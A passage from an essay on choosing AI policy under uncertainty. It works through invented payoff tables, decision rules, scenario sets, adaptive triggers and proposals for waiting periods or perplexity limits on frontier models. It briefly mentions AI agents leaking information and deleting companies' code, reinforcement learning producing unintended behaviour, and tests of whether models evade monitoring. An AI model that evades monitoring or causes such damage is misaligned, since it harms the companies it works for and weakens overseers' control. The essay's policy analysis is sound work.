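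|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8 | −40 |
| Restrict now | −8 | −4 | 10 |
| Build capacity | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The oldest rule for such a choice goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654 about dividing the stakes of an unfinished game. It is to multiply each payoff by its probability, add the results and take the policy with the highest total, or expected value. To keep the sums short, leave out decline for a moment and let p be the chance of acceleration. The expected values are

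wait: 8 − 48p

restrict now: −4 + 14p

build capacity: 7 − 5p

Capacity beats waiting if p is above 1/43, or about 2%, and beats restriction if p is below 11/19, or about 58%. Someone who thinks acceleration has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance should therefore both choose capacity. If decline were the only alternative to acceleration, capacity would be the best choice for p between about 9% and 64%.

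The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule in the 1940s, called maximin, that needs no probabilities. Under this rule, the ministry picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −40 for waiting, −8 for restriction and 2 for capacity, so the ministry would again choose capacity.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule, called minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Under acceleration, the best policy is restriction, which scores 10, while waiting scores −40 and so has a regret of 50. The ministry compares each policy's largest regret across the possible futures and picks the policy for which it is smallest.

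| Policy | Regret under decline | Regret under plateau | Regret under acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Restrict now | 18 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Build capacity | 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Capacity has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures.

In 1954, Savage published the best-known argument that a rational person should always act on probabilities. In the same book, he suggested a way to use regret in groups whose members disagree about the probabilities. Each member works out how much they would expect to lose under each policy compared with their own favourite, and the group picks the policy whose largest expected loss to any member is smallest. Suppose one official gives acceleration a 1% probability and another gives it 80%, with a plateau as the only alternative. If the group chose capacity, the first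 official would expect to lose 0.57 points compared with waiting, and the second would expect to lose 4.2 compared with restriction. If the group waited, the second would expect to lose 37.6 points, and if it restricted AI now, the first would expect to lose 11.4. The rule therefore selects capacity, which both officials can accept without changing their minds about AI.

### Using a range of probabilities

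When people can't agree on a single probability, they can still use a range. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why they might want to. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. They would have to think that red and black each have less than an even chance in that urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

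The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), gave a rule that fits this behaviour. The decision-maker keeps a set of priors instead of one, works out each option's expected value under every prior, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule is the same as Wald's if the set contains every possible prior, and the same as maximising ordinary expected value if it contains only one.

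Suppose the ministry's advisers put the chance of acceleration anywhere from 10% to 45%, with a plateau otherwise. Within that range, the lowest expected value is −13.6 for waiting (at 45%), −2.6 for restriction (at 10%) and 4.75 for capacity (at 45%). Capacity is therefore the best choice if the ministry judges each policy by its lowest expected value.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper by Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues, separates two claims the ministry might make about this result. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. It is "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Advisers whose probabilities are between 10% and 45% would find capacity better than both alternatives, so it meets the stricter, objective test, and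 the ministry can defend it to all of them.

### If the capacity doesn't work

Capacity has ranked first under every rule so far, mainly because of one number. The table gives it 2 points under acceleration, on the assumption that the testers notice the danger and the regulator acts in time. We can now change that 2 to −20 and keep the other scores the same.

Capacity's largest regret rises from 8 to 30, so restriction now has the lowest, at 18. Restriction is also the best choice by maximin. If plateau and acceleration are the only possibilities, capacity has the highest expected value only when the chance of acceleration is between about 5% and 27%. The advisers, whose estimates range from 10% to 45%, therefore no longer agree. Those below 27% should still prefer capacity and those above it should prefer restriction, so neither policy meets the stricter test. Restriction has the better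 lowest expected value across the advisers' range, at −2.6 compared with −5.15 for capacity.

The −20 can be read as an average. Suppose capacity yields 2 points under acceleration when it works, and −40, the same as waiting, when it fails. An average of −20 then means that it works about 48% of the time. If it works less than about 76% of the time, the average drops below −8, and restriction ranks above capacity by both maximin and minimax regret.

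The ministry has good reason to focus on that figure. Nobody can run an experiment to find the chance of acceleration, but officials can rehearse a response, time it, and see how often testers miss a fault planted in a model.

### Robust Decision Making

Real policies have more than three possible outcomes, and the payoffs depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a way to handle such policies after a long argument about what computer models are for. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set sail, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who built war simulations to predict the conflict. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics asked how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

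Robust Decision Making is one method for choosing a policy when the future is hard to predict. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts use models to test plans instead of to find the most likely future. A robust policy does acceptably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. A small invented example for the ministry's capacity policy shows how the steps repeat in a cycle.

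**Framing.** The ministry and the other parties write down their goals, the available policies, the quantities they are unsure of, and a model connecting all of these. The model here assumes that testers can foresee a dangerous ability three doublings of the time horizon before it arrives. If the time horizon doubles every d months, the regulator has 3d months to act, and the policy fails if acting takes longer.

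**Running many futures.** The parties disagree about the doubling time and how fast the regulator would respond, so the analysts try every combination of four doubling times (2, 3.5, 7 and 14 months) and four response times (3, 6, 12 and 24 months). That makes 16 futures. Published studies use hundreds or thousands.

| Doubling time | Time to act | Response times at which the policy fails |
|---|---|---|
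| 2 months | 6 months | 12 and 24 months |
| 3.5 months | 10.5 months | 12 and 24 months |
| 7 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| 14 months | 42 months | None |

**Finding what the failures have in common.** The policy fails in five futures. In four of them, the horizon doubles every 3.5 months or faster and the regulator needs a year or more. No future in which the policy succeeds meets both conditions. This pattern is easy to see in a table with two quantities, but with thirty, analysts use a computer to search for such patterns, a step they call scenario discovery. The scenario comes from testing the policy, whereas most scenario writers start with a story about the world.

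**Comparing and revising.** The parties can now see what they would have to believe to reject the policy, and they can try to fix it. Parliament might pass emergency powers in advance and cut the response time to six months. The revised policy works for all four doubling times, but with no margin when the horizon doubles every two months. The analysts then look for futures in which the revised policy fails. If the horizon doubled every month, the regulator would have only three months to respond and would fail again. The ministry has to decide whether guarding against that case is worthwhile, and the process repeats.

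The policy failed in five of the 16 futures, but that share depends on which futures the analysts chose to test, so it isn't a 31% chance of failure. If they had added doubling times of 20 and 30 months, the policy would have failed in five of 24. The method identifies the conditions under which a policy fails, and people still have to judge how likely those conditions are.

In 2000, Lempert and a colleague published an early study that used the full method to compare four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They kept 1,611 combinations of inputs that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet the emissions these projected for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise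 the tax and subsidies together did better, and when they did worse than the tax alone, the difference was usually small. The researchers then used a computer to search for futures that contradicted this conclusion and found none. Someone who doubted that climate change would be serious could see how strong that doubt had to be to justify dropping the subsidies.

AI policy has no model as well tested as the climate study's, which could discard any version that failed to reproduce fifty years of history. No such record supports the assumption that testers get three doublings of warning, and if that assumption is wrong, running a million futures instead of 16 will not help. For now, the method probably helps AI policymakers most by making them write down what would cause a plan to fail.

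### Five futures from London and ten endings from Brussels

Governments mostly use a simpler technique. They write a few detailed scenarios and ask how a policy would fare in each. Britain has one of the most developed sets, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. Its five scenarios follow three trajectories. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and speeds up sharply in "Take-Off". The scenarios also differ in who has access to the best models, how secure and widely used those models are, how many jobs they replace and how far countries cooperate.

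The office first used this method in 2023 to draw up an earlier set of futures. It took five uncertainties with two extremes each, cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 that made sense, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. Both sets leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The office suggests three exercises. Officials can start from a future they want and work back to the steps that lead there, test a policy in all five futures and note where it fails, or add a shock, such as the discovery that a safety check everyone relied on does not work.

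None of the five British scenarios includes a stall or decline in AI capability. They score capability from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026. The OECD's four scenarios do include a stall. However, the lowest British score may now require less further progress than it seemed to in June. On the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days, and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was already about a working week in November. Progress on that one measure could almost stop now and still match the slow trajectory. But the trajectory also includes gains in reliability and in learning on the job, which nobody has measured yet.

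Users of a scenario set can narrow it further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios to test its own plans and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". It assumed high capability, reasoning that what matters for health care is how well the system uses advanced AI. These three scenarios can test whether hospitals would cope with too much change, but not whether a plan to run clinics with fewer staff would collapse if AI still needed regular human help, as it does in "Slow Burn".

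*The future of AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff threw out the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the result with about 20 outside experts.

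One of its five scenarios is a plateau in which, by late 2026, progress has flattened, developers have run short of good data, and investors have lost interest in ever-larger models. That timing has proved wrong, since the best scores on Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both reached new highs in November. A ministry can still use the scenario to test a policy against a later plateau.

In one ending of that plateau, AI companies' shares crash in 2027 while ordinary people go on using cheap, helpful tools. In the other, a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and attacks overwhelm small firms and town councils. The invented payoff table gives waiting 8 points under a plateau, a score that fits only the first ending. The country could therefore do badly by waiting even if AI stopped improving.

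### Whether to put probabilities on scenarios

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The British report treats likelihood as outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it rather than about which was most probable.

There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to these scenarios. Probabilities need clearly defined outcomes, and the British scenarios overlap by design because the office expects the real future to combine parts of several. Knowing the chance that a detailed scenario will come true in full also does little to help an official decide whether to prepare for something like it. Finally, the outcomes depend on policy. A probability for "Take-Off" would have to assume that the British government does nothing,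 but a minister reading the report intends to act.

Numerical forecasts can also distort a debate. Opponents of a carbon tax or a limit on training runs can attack the forecast behind it without discussing whether the policy would make sense under other forecasts. Officials who read that AI progress has a 5% chance of plateauing may stop preparing for a plateau. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that looking for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, in problems such as climate change.

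Readers supply their own probabilities when a report gives none. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its five scenarios, so a reader may unintentionally treat them as equally likely. That would put 40% on slower progress, 40% on the present pace and 20% on take-off.

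The number of scenarios of each kind doesn't show how likely that kind is. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explains that it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the harmless case is unlikely. That is reasonable for a stress test, but anyone who judges probability by counting scenarios will overestimate how often open models lead to disaster.

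A policy choice can imply a probability even when the minister making it refuses to state one. If a plateau is the only alternative to acceleration, a minister who cares about expected value and restricts AI now is acting, under the first payoff table, as if acceleration had at least a 58% chance. If the same minister would say 20% when asked, the policy contradicts the minister's own estimate, and nobody would notice without asking. The Government Office for Science also makes a forecast when it lists as its first key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Stating a probability, such as 95% or 99%, would show readers how firmly the office rules out a stall and let them score the forecast in 2030.

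The office's claim that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty is too strong for AI. Ordinary measurements refuted the OECD's stall scenario within months of its starting point, and records of past technologies give at least a rough prior for a plateau. Even with such data, not everyone will agree on the probabilities.

In Germany, by contrast, the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* assigns probabilities to three scenarios for the 36 months from 2026: 5% to a plateau, 50% to the present pace continuing and 45% to acceleration. It lists events that would lead the institute to reconsider these figures, such as several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their research code. The institute promises to publish any change of more than five percentage points.

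The figures are useful partly because people can dispute them. One reason the institute gives for its 5% estimate is that no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation, but forecasters have agreed before and been wrong, and AI Impacts' list of stalled technologies would suggest about 11% over three years. The institute also defines a plateau as only marginal improvement, without saying how much is marginal. People in 2029 could therefore disagree about whether a plateau had happened, which makes the estimate hard to score.

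The institute sorts 33 proposed measures by these probabilities. It marks 20 as "no regret", meaning worth doing on any of the three paths. Of the rest, eight are marked as useful if AI keeps its pace or accelerates, and five as useful only if it accelerates. "No regret" here is looser than Savage's term. Building capacity has a positive payoff in every column of the invented table but still has a regret of 8 under acceleration, because restriction would have done better. The label also doesn't help a ministry with money for only five measures choose among the 20.

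A probability alone can't determine how urgent a measure is, either. The institute gives acceleration a 45% probability and ties five measures to it, including plans for a sudden loss of jobs. Whether to start on those plans now also depends on how much harm they would prevent and how long they would take to prepare.

A ministry can get most of the benefit of both approaches by using detailed stories to test policies and putting probabilities on a few plain, dated outcomes, such as the length of METR's time horizon at the end of 2028. It can ask each adviser for a range and publish the probability at which the choice of policy would change. If every adviser's range lies between 2% and 58% in the first table, the ministry can proceed with the law without settling the dispute about AI. The range in the second table is much narrower, from 5% to 27%, so the ministry has to address the disagreement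 there.

### Adding an option that nobody wants

A policy's regret depends, oddly, on which other policies are on the list. The ministry could add a worldwide halt to AI development to the first payoff table as a fourth policy, with payoffs of −30 under decline, −25 under a plateau and 25 under acceleration. The halt's largest regret would be 40, so the ministry wouldn't choose it. But it would raise the best possible result under acceleration from 10 to 25, which would raise capacity's largest regret from 8 to 23. Restriction's largest regret would stay at 18, because it occurs under decline. The ministry should then switch from capacity to restriction, even though it would have learned nothing new about either.

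A lobbyist who understood this could change the result by getting an extreme proposal onto the list. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, because each policy's score depends only on its own payoffs.

Defenders of regret can answer that the available options matter, because a country that could have had a worldwide halt loses something real by missing it. That is fair, but one ministry cannot order a worldwide halt, so the option doesn't belong on its list. A sensible check is to remove each losing option in turn and see whether the winner changes. If it does, the ministry shouldn't rest its case on regret alone.

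### One remote fear

Maximin has the opposite weakness, because a single bad outcome can determine the choice, however unlikely it is. In 1975, the economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone in New York who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person stays in New York.

The same can happen to the ministry. Suppose an adviser imagines a future in which thieves steal the testers' most dangerous findings. Capacity has a payoff of −9 in that future, while restriction does no worse than its usual −8. Restriction is then the maximin choice, even if the chance of the theft is one in a million.

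Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can limit this problem. If every prior in the set gives the theft a probability of at most 1%, capacity's lowest expected value falls only from 2 to 1.89, and it still ranks first. But somebody must decide that 1% is high enough, which is itself a judgement about probability. The ministry has then replaced a disputed number with an upper limit, and people can often agree on a limit when they can't agree on the number.

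A strong aversion to the worst case is easier to defend when the outcome would be irreversible. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, should be ready for events that a government could be forced to confront this decade. They mostly call for preparation, which does little harm if the worst case never comes, whereas choosing today's policy as if the worst case were certain can do a great deal of harm. Under decline, restriction loses 18 points against the best policy, and an unused contingency plan would lose far fewer.

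### What the word "robust" can hide

Whether a policy counts as robust depends on what people decide is acceptable performance, so an official can make a favourite policy robust by choosing the standard after seeing the results. In the first table, restriction and capacity are both robust if the standard is never falling below −10, but only capacity is if the standard is never falling below zero. If the standard is coming within five points of the best policy in every future, none of the three policies is robust, though waiting meets it in two of the three futures.

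The payoffs also involve judgements. The −40 for waiting under acceleration combines lost jobs, accidents and a foreign country's military lead, and people weigh these differently. Someone who thinks society would cope fairly well might use −5 instead. Capacity would then beat waiting only if the chance of acceleration, rather than a plateau, was above 12.5%, up from 2%. National averages also don't show who bears the losses. Restriction might cost a few companies a lot, while the harm it prevents would have fallen on everybody.

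Expected value also needs payoffs, so giving up on robustness wouldn't remove the need to make judgements about them. The fuller form of Robust Decision Making can make these judgements easier to see, because analysts score goals such as safety, income and freedom separately and let the parties argue over the trade-offs. Analysts can also rerun the test with an opponent's payoffs. If capacity still does well under the payoffs of someone who fears regulation more than AI, and of someone who fears the reverse, the ministry has a stronger argument than simply calling it robust. If it doesn't, the parties disagree about what they value, and a better forecast of AI progress would not settle that disagreement.

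## Policies that change when agreed signs appear

A ministry deciding whether to wait, restrict AI or build capacity doesn't have to choose once and for all. It can start now on measures that help in every future, and prepare costly ones to use only if agreed signs appear. Planners call this adaptive policy. The signs, called triggers, must be observable, and each is tied in advance to a specific policy change. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a trigger. Someone who expects AI to plateau, for example, concedes little by accepting strict rules for a level of AI they think nobody will reach.

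### London's flood defences

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into a planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners set out a long-term vision, commit to some short-term actions, and draw up a framework to guide later ones. The Dutch government's Delta Programme uses the method for flood protection.

Planners first work out the conditions under which each possible measure would stop working. A dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this an adaptation tipping point. Because it is a sea level rather than a date, people can agree on it even if one person expects the sea to reach it in 2060 and another in 2100. The planners then draw the measures as lines on a kind of metro map, with interchanges where the town could switch to another measure.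 A cheap dike may be a poor choice if it leaves no room for a higher one later. Finally, the planners choose signals that show when to start the next measure.

Britain's Environment Agency planned London's flood defences in much the same way, and the government approved the plan in 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, has protected the city since 1982. The agency estimated that the highest water levels might rise by between about 0.9 and 2.7 metres by 2100. Building for 2.7 metres at once could have wasted a lot of money, so the agency kept the Barrier, planned to raise the river walls in stages, and put off choosing a replacement. It listed ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the number of times the Barrier closes, and promised a full review every ten years.

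In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the Barrier 50 times, about the most it considers safe in a year. Of those closures, 41 were mainly to keep the tide out while heavy rain drained down the river, and the number soon fell back. Anyone watching only that number might have ordered a new barrier after that one winter. The ten-year review used the longer record, and in 2023 it led the agency to move the deadline for raising the walls through central London from 2065 to 2050.

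The plan has worked well through one false alarm and one real change, but its most expensive decision is still to come. The sea also rises by only millimetres a year, while AI leaves much less time between a warning sign and the event.

### Where a trigger must sit

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, danger begins when it reaches level D, and a response takes L months to put in place. If the measure stands at M when the response begins, it will have grown to M × 2^(L/d) when the response is ready. The response is in time only if that is no higher than D, so

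trigger ≤ D / 2^(L/d)

If the response takes 24 months and the measure doubles every seven months, the trigger must be set at about one eleventh of the danger level. If the measure doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at one sixty-fourth of that level.

The table applies the formula to METR's time horizon. It assumes that danger begins at an invented level of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

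| Time the response takes | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,490 hours | 1,190 hours |
| 6 months | 1,100 hours | 710 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 250 hours |
| 24 months | 190 hours | 31 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is already past the lowest figure in the table. If horizons double every four months, they will reach 2,000 hours in just under two years. If a law takes two years, a ministry that wants one in place by then is already slightly late. The ministry would have had trouble noticing this, because from May until November METR called its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

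The ministry also has to assume a doubling time. If it assumes seven months and the actual time is four, the horizon will grow from 190 to 2,000 hours in about 14 months, and the law will be 10 months late. If it assumes four and the actual time is seven, the law will be ready 18 months early. The ministry should assume the shorter doubling time unless 18 months of unnecessary rules would do more harm than 10 months without protection. The pace can also change after the ministry has set the trigger. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five.

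For a measure that rises by a steady number of points each year, the ministry subtracts the expected rise from the danger level instead of dividing. Epoch AI's index gained about 20 points in the past year, so a response that takes two years should begin when the index is 40 points below the danger level. At the longer-term trend of 14 points a year, it should begin 28 points below.

### Passing the law before the trigger

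A ministry can't do much to change the doubling time, d, but it can change its response time, L. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Halving L replaces the divisor in the formula with its square root. With a doubling time of four months, a response that takes 12 months instead of 24 can start at one eighth of the danger level instead of one sixty-fourth.

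Legislation is the easiest part to do early. Suppose the 24 months include two to test a model and publish the result, 16 to pass a law and six to hire inspectors. If parliament passes the law now but keeps its strictest powers dormant until the trigger, the delay falls to eight months, and the trigger can be set at a quarter of the danger level. Hiring the inspectors now as well would leave only the two months of testing.

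Some governments already legislate this way. Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit in any state where the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches a set level, usually 5%. The payments start without a new vote in Congress.

An early trigger may fire when the technology still looks harmless, and in the two-year case it fires when AI can do less than a week's work. Parliament may then be reluctant to let strict rules take effect. A shorter response time makes it easier to act because the trigger can come later, when the danger is closer and the evidence for it is stronger.

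### Training compute and dangerous abilities

Several laws on advanced AI use the computing power used to train a model as the sign that triggers their rules. Computing power is easy to measure and known before a model is finished, but it may stop tracking ability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI. But companies were already turning to models that reason at length when they answer.

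California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counted every stage of training, the law's definition doesn't cover those models.

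AI companies' safety frameworks use a model's abilities as the sign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, a company can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

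These thresholds are set at the danger level itself, so the formula leaves almost no time for a response. That can work for a public release, because the company can delay it until the safeguards are ready. It doesn't work for theft, since the model may be stolen as soon as it exists, or for a government that learns of the ability only on release day.

The tests are also noisy. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of another 50 succeed with it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, but the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance alone could easily produce it. The framework has to state beforehand whether such a result counts as crossing the threshold.

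### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines legislation that includes what Amodei calls a speed limit, meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human understanding. A company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it.

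This rule adjusts to the pace of progress. If AI plateaus, no significantly better models appear, so nobody has to wait. If progress accelerates, the wait applies more often. The rule's weakness is that "significantly" has no numerical threshold, so a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none qualifies.

Forecasters expect the delay to be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the proposed wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians have wide ranges and rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate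 the delay to superintelligence, which is partly why the two results agree.

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At the index's recent growth of 20 points a year, 60 days of progress is about 3.3 points and 90 days about 4.9, so a company under the rule would do its research with AI three to five points below its best.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock calculate that this delays superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic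 also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland's model puts the resulting delay at only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The criticism is fair if the aim is a delay of years. A waiting period also serves the smaller purpose of letting outside testers examine a model before it helps build the next one, and it would give them two months if they needed that long. Lifland supports the 14 days partly as practice, but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on ability thresholds, because people still disagree so much about whether a model is too dangerous.

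### Limits set by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" and that passing each capability threshold should require evidence of sufficient safeguards. Downes dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

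OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, which it considers the closest approximation to a model's IQ. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal includes no number for that limit, nobody to check it and no penalty for crossing it. Until someone supplies these, the proposal identifies a sign to watch but can't trigger a change in policy.

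Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three Claude models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum.

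The second objection is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing. According to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Companies often game rules with sharp thresholds. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

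Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that behaves in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods, and might then leap ahead once the limit rose.

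The example of GPT-4.5 and o3 holds even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and an early sign is valuable when responses are slow. Pachocki had also suggested using other measurements alongside it. But each company measures loss on its own data, so they would need a shared test before a common limit could work.

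Kaplan would add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. With several signs, someone has to decide how many must appear before the policy changes. Suppose there are three signs with independent errors, and each misses a real danger 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
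|---|---|---|
| Any one sign is enough | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

A company that acts only when all three signs appear can use more evidence and still miss half of all real dangers. Requiring any one sign suits a light response, such as an inspection, and requiring two suits a more burdensome one. Combining signs helps less if they tend to fail together, as they would if one company produced all of them.

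### Preparing without a trigger

Some measures don't need to wait for an agreed sign because they help however AI develops. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two RAND analysts, proposes a strategy of this kind for the United States. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race to AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

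The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike could wait to see whether a warning was real before launching. Similarly, a country resilient enough to absorb a shock from AI would lose less if a trigger fired late.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. A country's net gain from AI is its benefits minus its losses from accidents and misuse. If one country earns 100 a year from AI and loses 45 to such incidents, while a slower rival earns 80 and loses 15, the rival gains more, 65 to 55. Those numbers are invented, and Jackson's four future scenarios all assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, so they don't show whether resilience would be worthwhile if AI progress plateaued. Some resilience measures should be, because AI agents are already leaking information and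 deleting companies' code. Only a fifth of the firms in a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites had mature controls for such agents.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, another RAND paper (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), identifies two aims that opposing camps share: that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and that relations between rival powers stay stable enough to allow this. Agreement on these aims helps when people negotiate triggers, but the camps can still disagree about whether to act at 40 hours or 2,000.

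### Disputed readings and moved limits

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, is right at the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold has been crossed if only the top of the range must exceed it, but not if the whole range must. More careful measurement may not settle this quickly, since METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

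A trigger should therefore specify a threshold, who measures it, which part of the range counts, and what happens if the company withholds evidence. Using the top of the range is sensible for a response that imposes little burden. Treating the threshold as crossed when evidence is missing would also give companies a reason to share that evidence.

People also move limits when they reach them. Congress has raised or revised the legal limit on American government debt more than 75 times since 1960. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security rules so that they no longer covered some threats from its own staff, about a week before it applied those rules to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but when a change comes so close to the deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixes a mistake or just makes the rules easier to meet.

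Thresholds should be open to change, because the first ones will be partly wrong. A good rule would let the authority tighten a trigger at once but loosen it only after a delay, say six months, and with a published reason. Such a rule would make OpenAI's evolving limits more convincing, since those limits are meant to loosen as safety methods improve.

### False alarms and irreversible steps

Even a good alarm is often wrong when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose acceleration has a 10% chance of starting in a given year. An alarm catches 90% of real cases but also goes off in 20% of the other years. When it sounds, the chance that acceleration has started is

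(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

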